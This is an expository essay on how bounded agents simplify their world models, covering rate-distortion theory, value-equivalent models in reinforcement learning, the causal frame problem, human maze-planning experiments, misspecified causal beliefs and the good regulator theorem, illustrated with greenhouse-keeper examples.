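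The values of real facts are rarely independent. A moisture meter and the weight of a pot both show how wet the soil is, so either is worth 0.25 alone, but the second adds nothing to the first. One digit of a two-digit padlock code is almost worthless without the other, so a keeper who valued the digits one at a time would forget both. An agent therefore has to compare whole models, and 30 facts allow over a billion combinations. Facts also take different amounts of memory, with "sunny or dull" needing less than a temperature to a tenth of a degree. Rate-distortion theory handles both complications by counting the bits in a whole model.

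### The fewest bits for a tolerable loss

Claude Shannon created rate-distortion theory to find out how far one can compress a message if the receiver will tolerate some errors. Digital photographs and music files use compression of this kind. The theory starts with a source X, such as the weather, and a compressed version Z. A distortion d(x, z) measures how bad it is to have z in place of x. The rate is the mutual information I(X; Z), which is the average number of bits that the compressed version carries about the original. Two functions describe the best possible trade-off:

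R(D) = the smallest I(X; Z) for which the average distortion is at most D

D(R) = the smallest average distortion for which I(X; Z) is at most R

The rate-distortion function R(D) gives the fewest bits needed to keep loss within a tolerable limit. When the number of bits is fixed, its inverse, the distortion-rate function D(R), gives the smallest achievable loss. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) explain this inverse relationship in their short survey, *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*.

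Suppose the keeper wants to record whether each of 1,000 days was sunny or dull. If the two are equally likely and one day's weather doesn't help predict the next, a perfect record takes 1,000 bits. With only 500 bits, the keeper could record every other day and guess the rest, which would give about 250 errors. The best possible code would give only about 110. For this source, the minimum is R(D) = 1 − h(D) bits per day, where D is the fraction of wrong entries and h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). To get close to this limit, the keeper would need a long list of diaries written in advance and would store only the number of the one that best matches the actual weather. This works well only for long records. The first 500 bits remove about 390 of the 500 errors that pure guessing would produce, and the other 500 bits remove the remaining 110.

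The agent's goal enters through the choice of distortion measure. An agent needs to act well, which doesn't require reconstructing what it saw, so *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) measures distortion by the regret that compression causes. An agent avoids all such regret if it preserves just the distinctions that change which action is best. It can ignore some of those too if the expected regret is small enough. The value of the lost information can also serve as the distortion measure.

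The pharmacist in the earlier example had four equally common medicines, so recording which one is on the counter takes 2 bits. If the manager wants medicines that help at least 50% of patients, 1 bit is enough to make every decision correctly. At a threshold of 80%, perfect decisions need only 0.81 bits on average, because the answer is "no" three times out of four. If the manager tolerates one wrong decision in twenty, the requirement falls to 0.71 bits at the 50% threshold and 0.52 bits at the 80% threshold. Recording only "Reptol" or "Psylo" is useless at the 80% threshold, yet it takes 1 bit, which is more than perfect decisions need there.

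### How categories split as information becomes cheaper

Kinney and Watson's program drew categories from an agent's preferences. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, added a price for information and studied how the categories change with it. Their agent sees the state of the world w and takes action a with probability p(a | w). It chooses these probabilities to maximise

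E[U(w, a)] − (1/β) · I(W; A)

where I(W; A) is the information that the agent's action carries about the state, and 1/β is the price of information. An agent that does the same thing in every state pays nothing, while one that responds differently to every state pays the most. The best probabilities have the form

p(a | w) = p(a) · exp(βU(w, a)) / Z(w)

Here p(a) is how often the agent takes action a across all states, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent starts from its habits, p(a), and shifts towards actions that suit the present state. It shifts further when information is easier to process. The habits also depend on how the agent responds to each state, so a program finds both by guessing the habits, computing the responses, updating the habits to match, and repeating until neither changes.

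Genewein and colleagues tried this on a shop's recommender system. The system sees which of 13 items a customer has bought and suggests another. The ideal companion product, such as a sleeve for a laptop, scores 3 but is useless to anyone who bought something else. The best-seller from the item's category (computers, small appliances, fruit or baking) scores 2.2, and the best-seller from its super-category (electrical goods or food) scores 1.6. If the 13 purchases are equally common, the four simplest strategies compare as follows.

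| What the system distinguishes | Bits used | Average utility | Extra utility per extra bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.86 | – |
| 2 super-categories | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.74 |
| 4 categories | 1.99 | 2.20 | 0.60 |
| 13 items | 3.70 | 3.00 | 0.47 |

When the penalty per bit is above 0.74, the best of these strategies is to make the same recommendation to everybody. Below 0.74 it is best to distinguish super-categories, below 0.60 categories, and below 0.47 single items.

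The full solutions, which also allow random mixtures of recommendations, follow a similar pattern. As the penalty on using information fell, the set of recommendations in use went through stable stages separated by abrupt changes. Most stages corresponded to different levels of abstraction, and within a stage the system only became less random. Some categories split before others. At β = 1.3, the system recommended category best-sellers for most purchases but specific products for three of them.

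The program grouped laptops with monitors because the same recommendation worked fairly well for both. It had no measure of how similar the two products are. However, Genewein and colleagues had included the category and super-category best-sellers among the possible actions and assigned them utilities, so the hierarchy was already in the utilities. The penalty on information processing only determined when the program used each level.

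Some categories never split, as another simulation shows. An animal meets insects of sizes 2 to 4, rodents of sizes 6 to 8 and big cats of sizes 10 to 12. It can ambush, sneak up, flee or use more specialised hunting moves. The simulation applies one penalty for perceiving the size of the creature it meets and another for adapting the action to what it perceives. With both penalties low, the animal told the insects apart but treated all rodents alike and all cats alike, because tailoring its response to a particular size of rodent or cat would not have worked better. Its perception used about 2 bits. Genewein and colleagues compared it with an animal whose senses also carried 2 bits but registered size with some random error, and this animal hunted less successfully.

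When Genewein and colleagues tightened only the limit on how much the animal could adapt its actions, its perception became coarser too. The animal now distinguished only predators from prey, because it could no longer adapt its actions enough to treat insects and rodents differently. A limit on one part of an agent can therefore remove distinctions from another part that could easily have made them. Genewein and colleagues had no proof that their program always finds the best solution in this two-stage case, so the exact groupings are less certain than the general pattern.

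When the penalty on information is very high, the formula implies that an agent should always take the action that is best on average, because repeating one action carries no information about the state and so incurs no penalty. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports a different result from a simulation with three slot machines, whose expected rewards were −1, 0 and 1. As the penalty rose, the agent first stopped choosing the worst machine and then the middle one, as the formula would suggest. When the penalty rose much further, the agent went back to choosing among all three at random. Random choice also incurs no penalty, but it earns 0 on average, while always choosing the best machine earns 1. The agent probably returned to random choice because the program starts with all actions equally likely and runs for a fixed number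 of rounds, and each round changes those probabilities very little when the penalty is high. An agent that has to compute its own best simplification may run out of computation before finding it.

### Models that give the same plans

An agent that plans several steps ahead uses its model repeatedly, because each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model consists of the rewards r(s, a) for taking action a in state s and the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′. A value function v gives every state a number, typically the total reward that the agent can expect from then on. To evaluate a policy π, a planner repeatedly applies an update named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

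T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ · v(S′) ]

The policy supplies the action A, the model supplies the reward and the next state S′, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every policy and every function in those sets. The models can still differ greatly, because only their expected values have to match. Suppose a watered seedling can thrive (worth 1), survive (worth 0.5) or die (worth 0), and that in reality all watered seedlings survive without thriving. A model in which half thrive and half die is wrong about every plant but gives the correct expected value, 0.5. Planning with it does no harm until the keeper's values change. If thriving plants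 become worth 2, the false model gives an expected value of 1, while the true one still gives 0.5. Value equivalence therefore allows not only coarse-graining but also false predictions whose errors cancel out.

Grimm and colleagues show that only the true model gives the correct update for every policy and every value function. If a value function is 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else, the update gives the probability of reaching that state. Two models that agree on all such functions, for every action, therefore agree on every probability. If the agent can't represent the true model, none of the models available to it meets this requirement. When the model has to be correct for fewer policies or value functions, the set of acceptable models stays the same or grows, and the agent can choose whichever is easiest to store or learn.

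A small set of value functions can be enough to rule out every model but the true one, because two models that agree on several value functions also agree on every weighted sum of them. In a world with 10 states and 3 actions, 10 independent value functions and 3 suitable policies determine all 300 probabilities in the model. Each value function the agent can drop adds 30 to Grimm and colleagues' upper bound on the number of dimensions in which the acceptable models can vary. An agent therefore gains most from value equivalence when its goals are few and closely related.

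Grimm and colleagues prove that, among the models a bounded agent can represent, the one that best fits the observations may fail the test of value equivalence even though another would pass it. A keeper with room for one pattern might fit the diary best by predicting the condensation on the glass, which changes every day, and so have no room left for soil moisture. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, points out that the classical methods of learning a model ignore how the agent will use it.

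### Picking a simplified model to learn

An agent with little capacity may be unable to represent any model that is exactly value equivalent to the true one. It also doesn't initially know which model is true. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) address both problems in *Deciding What to Model* by combining value equivalence with rate-distortion theory. They measure distortion as the square of the largest gap between two models' Bellman updates, across all states and all the policies and value functions in the chosen sets. A distortion limit of D = 0 requires exact value equivalence, and a higher limit allows cruder models.

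Their algorithm modifies an older method called posterior sampling. An agent using the older method draws one model at random from its current beliefs, acts as if that model were true, and updates its beliefs with what it observes. It keeps doing this until it has identified the entire environment, including the parts that hardly affect its reward. Arumugam and Van Roy add a compression step. In each episode, which is a run of H actions, the agent does the following:

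1. It takes its current beliefs about the true environment and computes the compression rule that keeps the fewest bits while holding the expected distortion to at most D. This rule turns a full model into a simplified one.
2. It draws one full model at random from its beliefs.
3. It applies the rule to that model to get a simplified model.
4. It works out the best policy for the simplified model.
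5. It follows that policy for one episode and records the results.
6. It updates its beliefs about the true environment and starts again.

Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate the benefit with an agent that plays many games at once, with each action counting as a move in all of them. The maximum reward per move is 1 in the first game, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. An agent using posterior sampling tries to master every game, whereas one using the new algorithm can concentrate on the first few. This is like the keeper's five facts, except that the rewards shrink much more slowly. With 1,000 games, each of the last 900 gives less than 0.01 per move, but together they could account for 31% of the maximum reward. An agent can safely ignore any one of them, but perhaps not all of them. The algorithm accounts for this because its distortion applies to the whole model.

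Arumugam and Van Roy prove an upper bound on the algorithm's expected regret over K episodes, in two forms:

Regret ≤ √(Γ · K · R(D)) + 2KH√D

Regret ≤ √(Γ · K · R) + 2KH√D(R)

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Γ is an upper bound on the ratio of the agent's squared expected regret in an episode to the information it gains in that episode. The first form applies when the designer sets the tolerable distortion D, and it bounds regret while the agent learns the simplest model that meets this standard. The second applies when the designer knows that the agent can acquire only R bits, and it bounds regret for the best model that those bits allow. In both, the left-hand term is the regret from learning the simplified model, and the right-hand term is the regret from the simplification itself.

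As the agent gains experience, the part of the regret bound that comes from learning shrinks, but the part that comes from the distortion D does not. Suppose an episode has 10 steps, D is 0.0001, and both Γ and R(D) are 100. After K episodes, the bound on average regret per episode is 100/√K + 0.2, out of a possible reward of 10. It is 1.2 after 10,000 episodes and 0.3 after a million, but it never falls below 0.2. Reducing D would lower that limit, but the agent would then have more to learn.

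A narrower purpose also makes learning faster. Arumugam and Van Roy's alternative distortion compares how good each action is if the agent behaves optimally afterwards, and ignores all other policies. For exact equivalence in an environment with finitely many states, 100 times as many states makes the original bound 100 times larger but the new one only 10 times larger.

Arumugam and Van Roy assume in their proofs that some finite cap Γ exists, and leave it to later work to establish this. A bigger difficulty for a bounded agent is that R counts the bits the agent acquires about its environment, but not the memory and computation it needs to choose them. To carry out the first two steps, the agent must hold beliefs about full models of its world and search through ways of compressing them. An agent that is part of its world, and much smaller than it, can't do this. Arumugam and Van Roy call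 running the algorithm in large environments an open problem. Their result shows what is worth learning when experience is limited, but it ignores the limits on memory and computation that would make a simplified model necessary.

### One form of representation or many

*Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) treats people and machines as channels that carry information from situations to actions. On this view, the same theory covers artificial agents, because they are channels whose capacity their designers chose. But a count of bits doesn't capture the form in which an agent holds its information. That form affects how much memory and time the agent needs, as with the table and the booklet for solving a Rubik's cube.

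The psychologist Isaac Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, objects that much research on bounded rationality fixes one form of representation in advance. Researchers typically assume the mind holds a full probability model of a problem, then look for the least demanding way to approximate its answers. Davis argues that this covers only half of the choice, since an agent might do better with another kind of representation. Davis is criticizing a style of psychology, not rate-distortion theory, but the objection also applies to the theory because mutual information is the same however an agent encodes what it knows.

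Davis replies with a pluralist view, in which an agent chooses the form of representation and the method of using it together. To predict a shopper's next step in a grocery store, an agent could use a table of scripts that lists the probability of each next step after every possible path so far. Looking up the answer takes a single operation, but if the shopper can move in four directions, there are over a million possible ten-step paths, and the table is useless in another shop. The agent could instead represent the shopper's goals, such as a recipe and the ingredients it requires. This model needs far fewer stored numbers and can learn from what the shopper does elsewhere. For example, knowing that someone likes hamburgers helps predict what they will do in an airport as well as in a grocery store.

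The model with goals takes more work to use, and how much depends on the method. An exact calculation goes through every combination of sub-goals. Sampling instead simulates random shoppers until one happens to follow the observed path. If each sub-goal has 10 possible values and the shopper has taken a few steps, Davis's formulas give roughly these figures:

| Sub-goals | Chance of the observed path | Operations for an exact calculation | Random choices for one sample |
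|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 7,000,000 |

The exact method is better when there are few sub-goals, and sampling is better when there are many and the shopper does nothing surprising. The comparison isn't quite fair, because one sample gives only a single guess while the exact method gives a probability. Davis acknowledges that a full comparison would need to include a penalty for wrong answers.

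To compare representations across many tasks, Davis proposes a "value of representation". For a representation r, it is

EU(r) = Σ P(t) · U(r, t) − C_memory(r) − C_learning(r)

where P(t) is the probability of facing task t, and U(r, t) is the reward minus the computing cost when the agent uses the best method for that representation and task. The last two terms are the costs of storing the representation and of learning it. A table of scripts may win if the agent will only ever watch one small shop, while a model with goals has the advantage if the tasks are varied.

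If Davis is right, the categories an agent uses depend on its mix of memory and time, not just on its total capacity. An agent with plenty of memory but little time might predict shoppers well without the concept of a goal. An agent with little memory but more time would have a reason to develop that concept, because it replaces many separate scripts.

The pluralist view is harder to test than the simpler theories, since a researcher who can vary the representations, the methods and the effort each requires could fit almost any behaviour. Davis suggests testing it by measuring how consistent people's answers are. People who calculate exactly should give more consistent answers than people who sample, so consistency should change sharply at the point where one method begins to take less effort than the other. Davis notes that few experiments have examined how flexibly people change their representations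 to suit a task.

Davis also admits two difficulties with the formula. It needs probabilities that are rarely available, which is also a problem for an agent whose goals may change. And searching all possible representations for the best one could take far more computation than solving the original problem. Davis points to recent models of learning that avoid this search by storing representations that have worked before, reusing their parts and changing them a little at a time. Such a learner can improve its representation but isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

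## How an agent can judge relevance without modelling everything first

Finding a good representation is especially hard when an agent is deciding what to leave out. To find out what she would lose by ignoring the colour of her flowerpots, a greenhouse keeper has to compare her best choice under a model that includes colour with her best choice under one that doesn't. An agent that checked every variable this way would have to build the full model just to learn which parts to drop. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that this takes more computation than simply using the full model.

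If the keeper first makes a rough guess about which variables deserve a closer look, that guess is also a judgement of relevance. It raises the same question, which leads to a regress.

Judging relevance without modelling everything first is one form of the frame problem. In 1987, Clark Glymour imagined someone with an enormous amount of stuff and a task that needs some of it, and asked, "what is the relevant stuff for the task?" The person can't safely rule anything out in advance. For someone growing plants, even the colour of the pots would matter if dark pots overheated the roots. In the causal form of the problem, a person knows a vast network of causes and effects, at least implicitly, and has to pick out the part relevant to the question.

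The regress depends on the assumption that an agent may leave a variable out only after judging it irrelevant. An agent can avoid making that judgement by starting with an almost empty model and adding a variable when something prompts it to. It will miss some variables that matter, and it may never find out.

### What the best small model would contain

Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, ask which small model a person ought to reason with. Let P be the person's full model and P* a submodel with fewer variables. The best submodel is the one that minimises

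KL(P ‖ P*) + c(P*)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far the submodel's answer to the question departs from the full model's answer. The second is a penalty for using the submodel, such as a fixed amount per variable. As with the keeper's five facts, a variable is worth including only if it reduces the first term by more than it adds to the second. Some variables are easy to rule out. If the keeper has already measured the soil moisture, and rain affects the roots only through moisture, the keeper can leave out last night's rain without changing the answer.

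Icard and Goodman's first example is an endless chain of days. Each day has high or low air pressure, which stays the same the next day with probability 0.9, and the sky (sunny or cloudy) matches the pressure with probability 0.8. The whole past bears on today's weather, but distant days matter little. A forecaster who knows yesterday's pressure can guess today's correctly 90% of the time, compared with 55% for one who knows only the pressure ten days ago. If each extra day in the model carries a penalty equal to 0.02 bits of accuracy, the best model covers three days. For more changeable weather, it covers one or two.

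In the second example, Mary is wearing cycling gloves. She may be going cycling, in which case she has her bicycle, or she may have lost her usual gloves. Suppose cycling and lost gloves each have a probability of one half, and each always leads her to wear cycling gloves. The full model then gives a 67% chance that Mary has her bicycle. A submodel that leaves out the lost gloves gives 95%, which is badly overconfident.

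The error does little harm to someone who only has to guess whether the bicycle is there, since both models favour "yes", which is right 67% of the time. Icard and Goodman also consider a person who guesses by imagining a single case at random from the model. This person is right 56% of the time with the full model and 66% with the submodel, because the submodel is overconfident and so leads to "yes" more often. This advantage depends on the crude way of guessing, so it is a poor general argument for ignoring causes. The average over more than seven million settings of the probabilities is more informative, and it shows that someone who guesses this way loses only 0.024 by ignoring the lost gloves, where a right guess is worth 1.

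Fernbach and colleagues found that people tend to ignore alternative causes in prediction (reasoning from cause to effect) but consider them in diagnosis (reasoning from effect to cause). In Icard and Goodman's calculations, ignoring the alternative loses an average of 0.36 bits in prediction and 0.92 in diagnosis, so people simplify where it does less damage. However, this holds only for people who calculate fairly accurately. For someone who decides from one imagined case, ignoring the alternative loses over four times as much utility on average in prediction as in diagnosis. People also ignore alternatives in particular cases where doing so leads to serious mistakes. Icard and Goodman suggest that the mind may adjust its models to the general type of question rather than to each question.

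The formula doesn't stop the regress, because computing the divergence from the full model requires having the full model. Icard and Goodman say their analysis takes a "god's eye" view and leaves open how a mind finds the right submodel while reasoning.

### How people simplify a maze

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, which *Nature* published in 2022, tested whether people's simplified models contain what such a theory recommends. They call a simplified model of a task a construal. In their mazes, a construal c is a set of obstacles that the planner takes into account, and its value is

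VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here π_c is the best plan according to the construal, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real maze, and C(c) is the number of obstacles in the construal. For example, a planner might ignore the couch when working out how to pull a coffee table across a living room. The plan works perfectly in the simplified room, but the planner backs into the couch in the real one, and U measures what happens in the real room. Each step through the maze lowers the construal's value by 1, as does each obstacle included in the construal, so an obstacle is worth including only if it saves more than one step.

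Ho and colleagues analysed 161 people's results on twelve mazes. Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with a cross of walls in the middle and seven obstacles. Participants moved a dot to a goal, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers sorted the 84 obstacles by whether the theory included them and by whether average awareness was above the midpoint of the scale. The two classifications had a correlation of about 0.5.

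Ho and colleagues also tested whether awareness simply reflected what people looked at or passed on the way. In a second set of mazes, some obstacles lay far from the best route but still affected which route was best. The obstacles disappeared once the dot began to move, and 78 people later had to say which of two positions an obstacle had occupied. The theory predicted their accuracy and confidence, even after the researchers controlled for the memories of 88 people who had only looked at the same patterns and 80 who had followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along someone else's route. In another version, people uncovered hidden obstacles with a mouse while planning. The researchers also compared their theory with ten rival predictors, including distance from the route and several search methods. On all nine measures, removing their theory from the combined statistical model caused the largest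 or second-largest loss of fit.

There is good evidence that people leave out obstacles selectively, but how they choose which ones is less clear. The computer model made its predictions by forming a plan for each of the 128 possible sets of obstacles and testing every plan in the complete maze. With 20 obstacles, there would be over a million sets. Ho and colleagues state that this procedure is not meant to describe what people do.

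Later work suggests that people use something simpler. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reanalysed two of these data sets and added a laboratory experiment with eye tracking. People were more aware of an irrelevant obstacle if it stood near relevant ones, as if attention spread to everything within a few squares. Blurring Ho and colleagues' predictions over three squares improved the fit in all three data sets. It didn't help in mazes where the relevant obstacles were all on one side, which people found easier to simplify. People also got through the maze faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the original theory's predictions. This is a problem for the theory, though the layout of the mazes may account for some of it.

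### Adding objects only when they get in the way

Chen and colleagues propose a method that needs no comparison between construals. In the maze, their "just-in-time" model works like this:

1. Start with only the dot, the goal and the central walls.
2. Plan a route as if nothing else were there.
3. Before each imagined step, check whether the next square contains an obstacle.
4. If it does, add that obstacle to the model and plan again from the current square.
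5. Forget obstacles with a probability that depends on how long ago the model added them.

If the route runs into two obstacles, this method makes three plans instead of 128, without checking whether the other five obstacles matter. On 40 randomly generated mazes, it gave the best balance of route length, computation and memory for most combinations of penalties on computation and memory use. Planning with every obstacle was better when the penalty was low for memory and high for computation, and Ho and colleagues' method was better when there was no penalty for computation and a low one for memory.

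The just-in-time model also predicts people's behaviour better. In a second task, participants saw a ball suspended above an array of bumpers and predicted where it would land. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's behaviour.

| What people did | Just-in-time | Ho and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered obstacles in a maze | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Uncovered hidden obstacles (two experiments) | 0.88 and 0.95 | 0.65 and 0.74 |
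| Remembered bumpers | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Remembered bumpers chosen to separate the two models | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The last row is the most informative. Chen and colleagues placed some bumpers where the ball would hit them but still land in the same bucket, so ignoring them wouldn't change the answer. Other bumpers could change which bucket the ball landed in, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. People remembered the first kind better. They seem to include whatever the ball hits in their mental simulation, whether or not it affects the answer. This fits poorly with a strict version of the view that goals decide which distinctions matter. The goal still matters because it determines where the simulation goes, but people don't use it to screen each object for its effect on the choice.

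The method takes little computation but may produce a longer route, because it includes only obstacles on the routes it happens to try. It also depends on features of the two tasks: the whole scene stays visible, nothing moves until the dot or the ball does, and an obstacle affects only what comes close to it. A planner who has forgotten an obstacle can therefore find it again by looking, but a glance would not reveal root rot or next week's frost. Chen and colleagues expect that people in familiar places combine this kind of looking ahead with what they have already learned.

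### When feedback never exposes the missing cause

When an imagined route runs into a wall, the agent learns that its model left out the wall. Many omissions in ordinary life produce no such signal. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives the example of a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign with holiday sales that might have happened anyway. The firm's sales figures are consistent with this belief every year.

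In *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2016), the economist Ran Spiegler models a decision-maker that fits a wrong causal diagram to long-run data and then acts on the result. The data include past actions, so the decision-maker's behaviour helps produce the evidence for its beliefs. Spiegler looks for a personal equilibrium, in which the decision-maker's actions are best given its beliefs and its beliefs fit the data those actions generate.

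*Behavioral Causal Inference* (Spiegler, 2023) studies people who mistake a correlation for an effect because they leave out a common cause. In a greenhouse version of this mistake, a keeper sprays seedlings with a seaweed tonic that does nothing. Half of all days are sunny, and the seedlings grow only on sunny days. A day's growth is worth 1 to the keeper. Spraying is no trouble on sunny days, but on dull days it is a chore that reduces the keeper's payoff by 0.6. The keeper's diary records spraying and growth but not the weather, so the keeper takes the difference in growth between sprayed and unsprayed days to be the effect of the tonic. The keeper always sprays on sunny days and has to decide how often to spray on dull ones.

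| Dull days sprayed | Sprayed days with growth | Unsprayed days with growth | Apparent effect | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | Spray more |
| One third | 75% | 0% | 0.75 | Spray more |
| Two thirds | 60% | 0% | 0.60 | No change |
| Nearly all | Just over 50% | 0% | Just over 0.50 | Spray less |

The keeper settles on two thirds of dull days, when the tonic's apparent effect equals the cost of the chore. From then on, the diary matches the keeper's expectations, so keeping the same diary for longer would not help, and the keeper wastes 0.2 per day on average.

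The keeper's behaviour also limits the loss. Every spraying on a dull day adds a failure to the record and makes the tonic look weaker. Spiegler proves that in a case like this the loss can't exceed the probability of a sunny day times that of a dull day, which is 0.25 here. If spraying were equally tiresome in all weathers, the error would disappear, because the keeper would have no reason to spray more on sunny days and the diary would show no link between tonic and growth.

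When many people learn from shared records, the outcome depends on how the factors they each leave out overlap. Suppose everyone has the same tastes and the tonic again does nothing. If people's records can be ranked so that each includes everything in the one below it, Spiegler finds that nobody loses in equilibrium. If one person tracks sun but not humidity and another tracks humidity but not sun, each person's habits can mislead the other, and the largest possible loss is as great as if equilibrium imposed no limit. So a community whose members use different partial models is not always safer than one whose members all use the same one. Ambuehl and colleagues note that most economic work on such mistaken models is still theoretical, so we can learn more from it about how omissions could persist than about how often they do.

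In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) consider an agent that intervenes, observes some of the results and updates its beliefs about which causal model is true. The agent is in a steady state if its action is the best one given its beliefs and nothing it observes changes those beliefs. In their example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise. The tribe expects a utility of 9 from performing the ritual and 0 from skipping it. The sun rises each morning, as predicted. Skipping the ritual once would refute the belief, but the tribe is certain of its model, so it expects to learn nothing by skipping it.

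Their other example is the story of a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras without considering that people might breed them. The governor expected a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. The actual result was −5, which was inconsistent with the governor's model, so the governor revised the model and withdrew the bounty. Unlike the tribe, the governor happened to prefer an action that exposed the mistake, though the governor was no more cautious.

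When chance affects the results, an agent may never settle. Suppose an agent is sure that one of two levers pays off 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which, and both actually pay off 50% of the time. After pulling the right-hand lever for long enough, the agent concludes that the left-hand one must be better and switches, and then the same happens with the left-hand lever. Halpern and colleagues prove that this agent keeps switching back and forth forever.

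They also describe an agent that suspects its model is incomplete without knowing how. It gives each action a probability of surprise and places a value on being surprised. Suppose the ritual brings the tribe 9 per day, and the tribe discounts each day by 10% relative to the one before and sees no chance of surprise in the ritual. Performing it for ever is worth 90, while missing it once and then resuming is worth 81 if the tribe's model is right. If the tribe values a surprise at 100, it should miss a ritual only if it thinks a surprise is at least 47% likely. If the ritual brought only 1 per day, a 1.1% chance would be enough. The better an agent is doing by its own standards, therefore, the less reason it has to look for what its model has missed.

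### Which answers stop the regress

Some proposals replace the problem with a similar one. Ho and colleagues' formula requires testing every plan in the full maze, and Icard and Goodman's requires the full model's answer. The self-suspecting agent needs a probability of surprise, and Halpern and colleagues don't explain how it would get a sensible one. An outside observer may notice what an agent is ignoring. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses Ho and colleagues' theory in reverse, to infer from people's behaviour which details, such as ice, they tend to ignore. But the observer's own model must include the ice.

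Learned rules of thumb stop the regress when the agent chooses. A keeper who has learned to check the soil and ignore the pots doesn't have to work out why. But Chen and colleagues point out that estimates of relevance based on past experience don't transfer easily to new tasks. People also hold on to old simplifications. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* reports two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, in which a model that assumes people avoid both detail and switching between simplifications explained when participants planned well and when they got stuck.

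Selection, whether by evolution or by training, can produce such rules without anyone judging relevance. If many keepers each ignore something different, the ones who ignore soil moisture lose more plants and go out of business. Selection depends only on results, so it needs no model of the greenhouse. The tendency to attend to things that are close together may have arisen this way, since obstacles in real scenes often come in groups.

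However, selection can act only against omissions that have already made a visible difference. Suppose about 17.5% of plants wilt. An omission that causes five more plants in 100 to wilt can be distinguished from chance (by two standard errors) with fewer than 500 plants in each group, but one that causes one more in 1,000 to wilt requires over a million in each. If the greenhouse roof has never failed, past selection won't have favoured keepers who think about the roof.

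Tests that take little effort also stop the regress, as long as the agent can run them without first deciding what matters. One such test is looking at the next square, but it works only for nearby, visible causes. Another is noticing when something is surprising. Icard and Goodman cite evidence that people add a new cause when they meet an apparent contradiction. Halpern and colleagues cite a theory by Bramley and colleagues in which people keep a single causal model and make small changes to it. Surprise works as a test for the governor but not for the tribe, because the tribe's model never fails.

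A random trial can reveal errors that never surprise the agent. If the keeper tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to spray, seedlings would grow on about half of the sprayed days and about half of the unsprayed ones, and the tonic would stop looking useful. This would work even if the keeper had never thought of the sun, because a coin toss breaks the link between spraying and every common cause. The trial wouldn't identify the sun as the missing variable, and the agent must be willing to act against its own model for a while. That is harder for the tribe, which would risk what it believes would be a day without sun, than for the keeper, who would only skip the tonic on some sunny mornings.

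## What success across many goals forces an agent to know

The tribe can keep believing that its dawn ritual makes the sun rise because none of its goals require skipping the ritual. If it also wanted to cross a desert, and could do so only by skipping the ritual for a few days, it would soon discover that the sun rises anyway. An agent that succeeds at many different goals can be wrong about less of its world, and several theorems show how much it must know. These theorems start from what the agent can do and assume nothing about how evolution, training or a programmer produced it.

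### The good regulator theorem and its repair

The oldest of these results is the good regulator theorem. A regulator is anything that acts to keep a system steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) stated that any regulator that works as well and as simply as possible must have the same structure as the system it controls.

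Conant and Ashby's proof supports much less. It defines a successful regulator as one that makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and it assumes that the regulator sees the exact state of the system. Such a regulator never gains by choosing at random between responses that lead to different outcomes, because sticking to one of them makes the outcome more predictable. If it also avoids choosing at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, it responds to each state in one fixed way. Conant and Ashby count any regulator that does this as a model of the system.

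A heater that stays on full whatever the temperature meets that definition. So does a device that just copies its input, as Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that a definition this permissive covers systems with no internal model, so the theorem gives no evidence that models are necessary. A predictable outcome can also be a bad one, such as a greenhouse in which every plant is dead.

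Wentworth repairs the theorem by describing a situation in which an agent would have a use for a model. The agent first receives information X about a system S, keeps a summary M, and discards the rest. Later it receives further information Y, which determines what "game" it is playing, and it then acts on M and Y alone. Wentworth assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that M holds as little information as possible. The games must also be varied enough that whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for S, at least one game has a different best strategy for each. Under these conditions, M must encode the probabilities of S given X and nothing else.

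Suppose a greenhouse keeper reads the instruments each evening and leaves a short note for an assistant, who learns the day's job only at dawn. The readings can imply a 20%, 60% or 70% chance of frost. If the job is always to guess whether there will be frost, the note only needs to say "likely" or "unlikely". If the assistant sometimes has to decide whether to light a heater that is worth its fuel only when the chance exceeds 65%, the note must also distinguish 60% from 70%. With enough jobs that have different thresholds, the note has to give the probability itself.

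This theorem's result depends mainly on the variety of games. The note contains no information about greenfly unless greenfly are part of S, and Wentworth's conditions don't determine what S should include.

### Inferring a probability from an agent's choices

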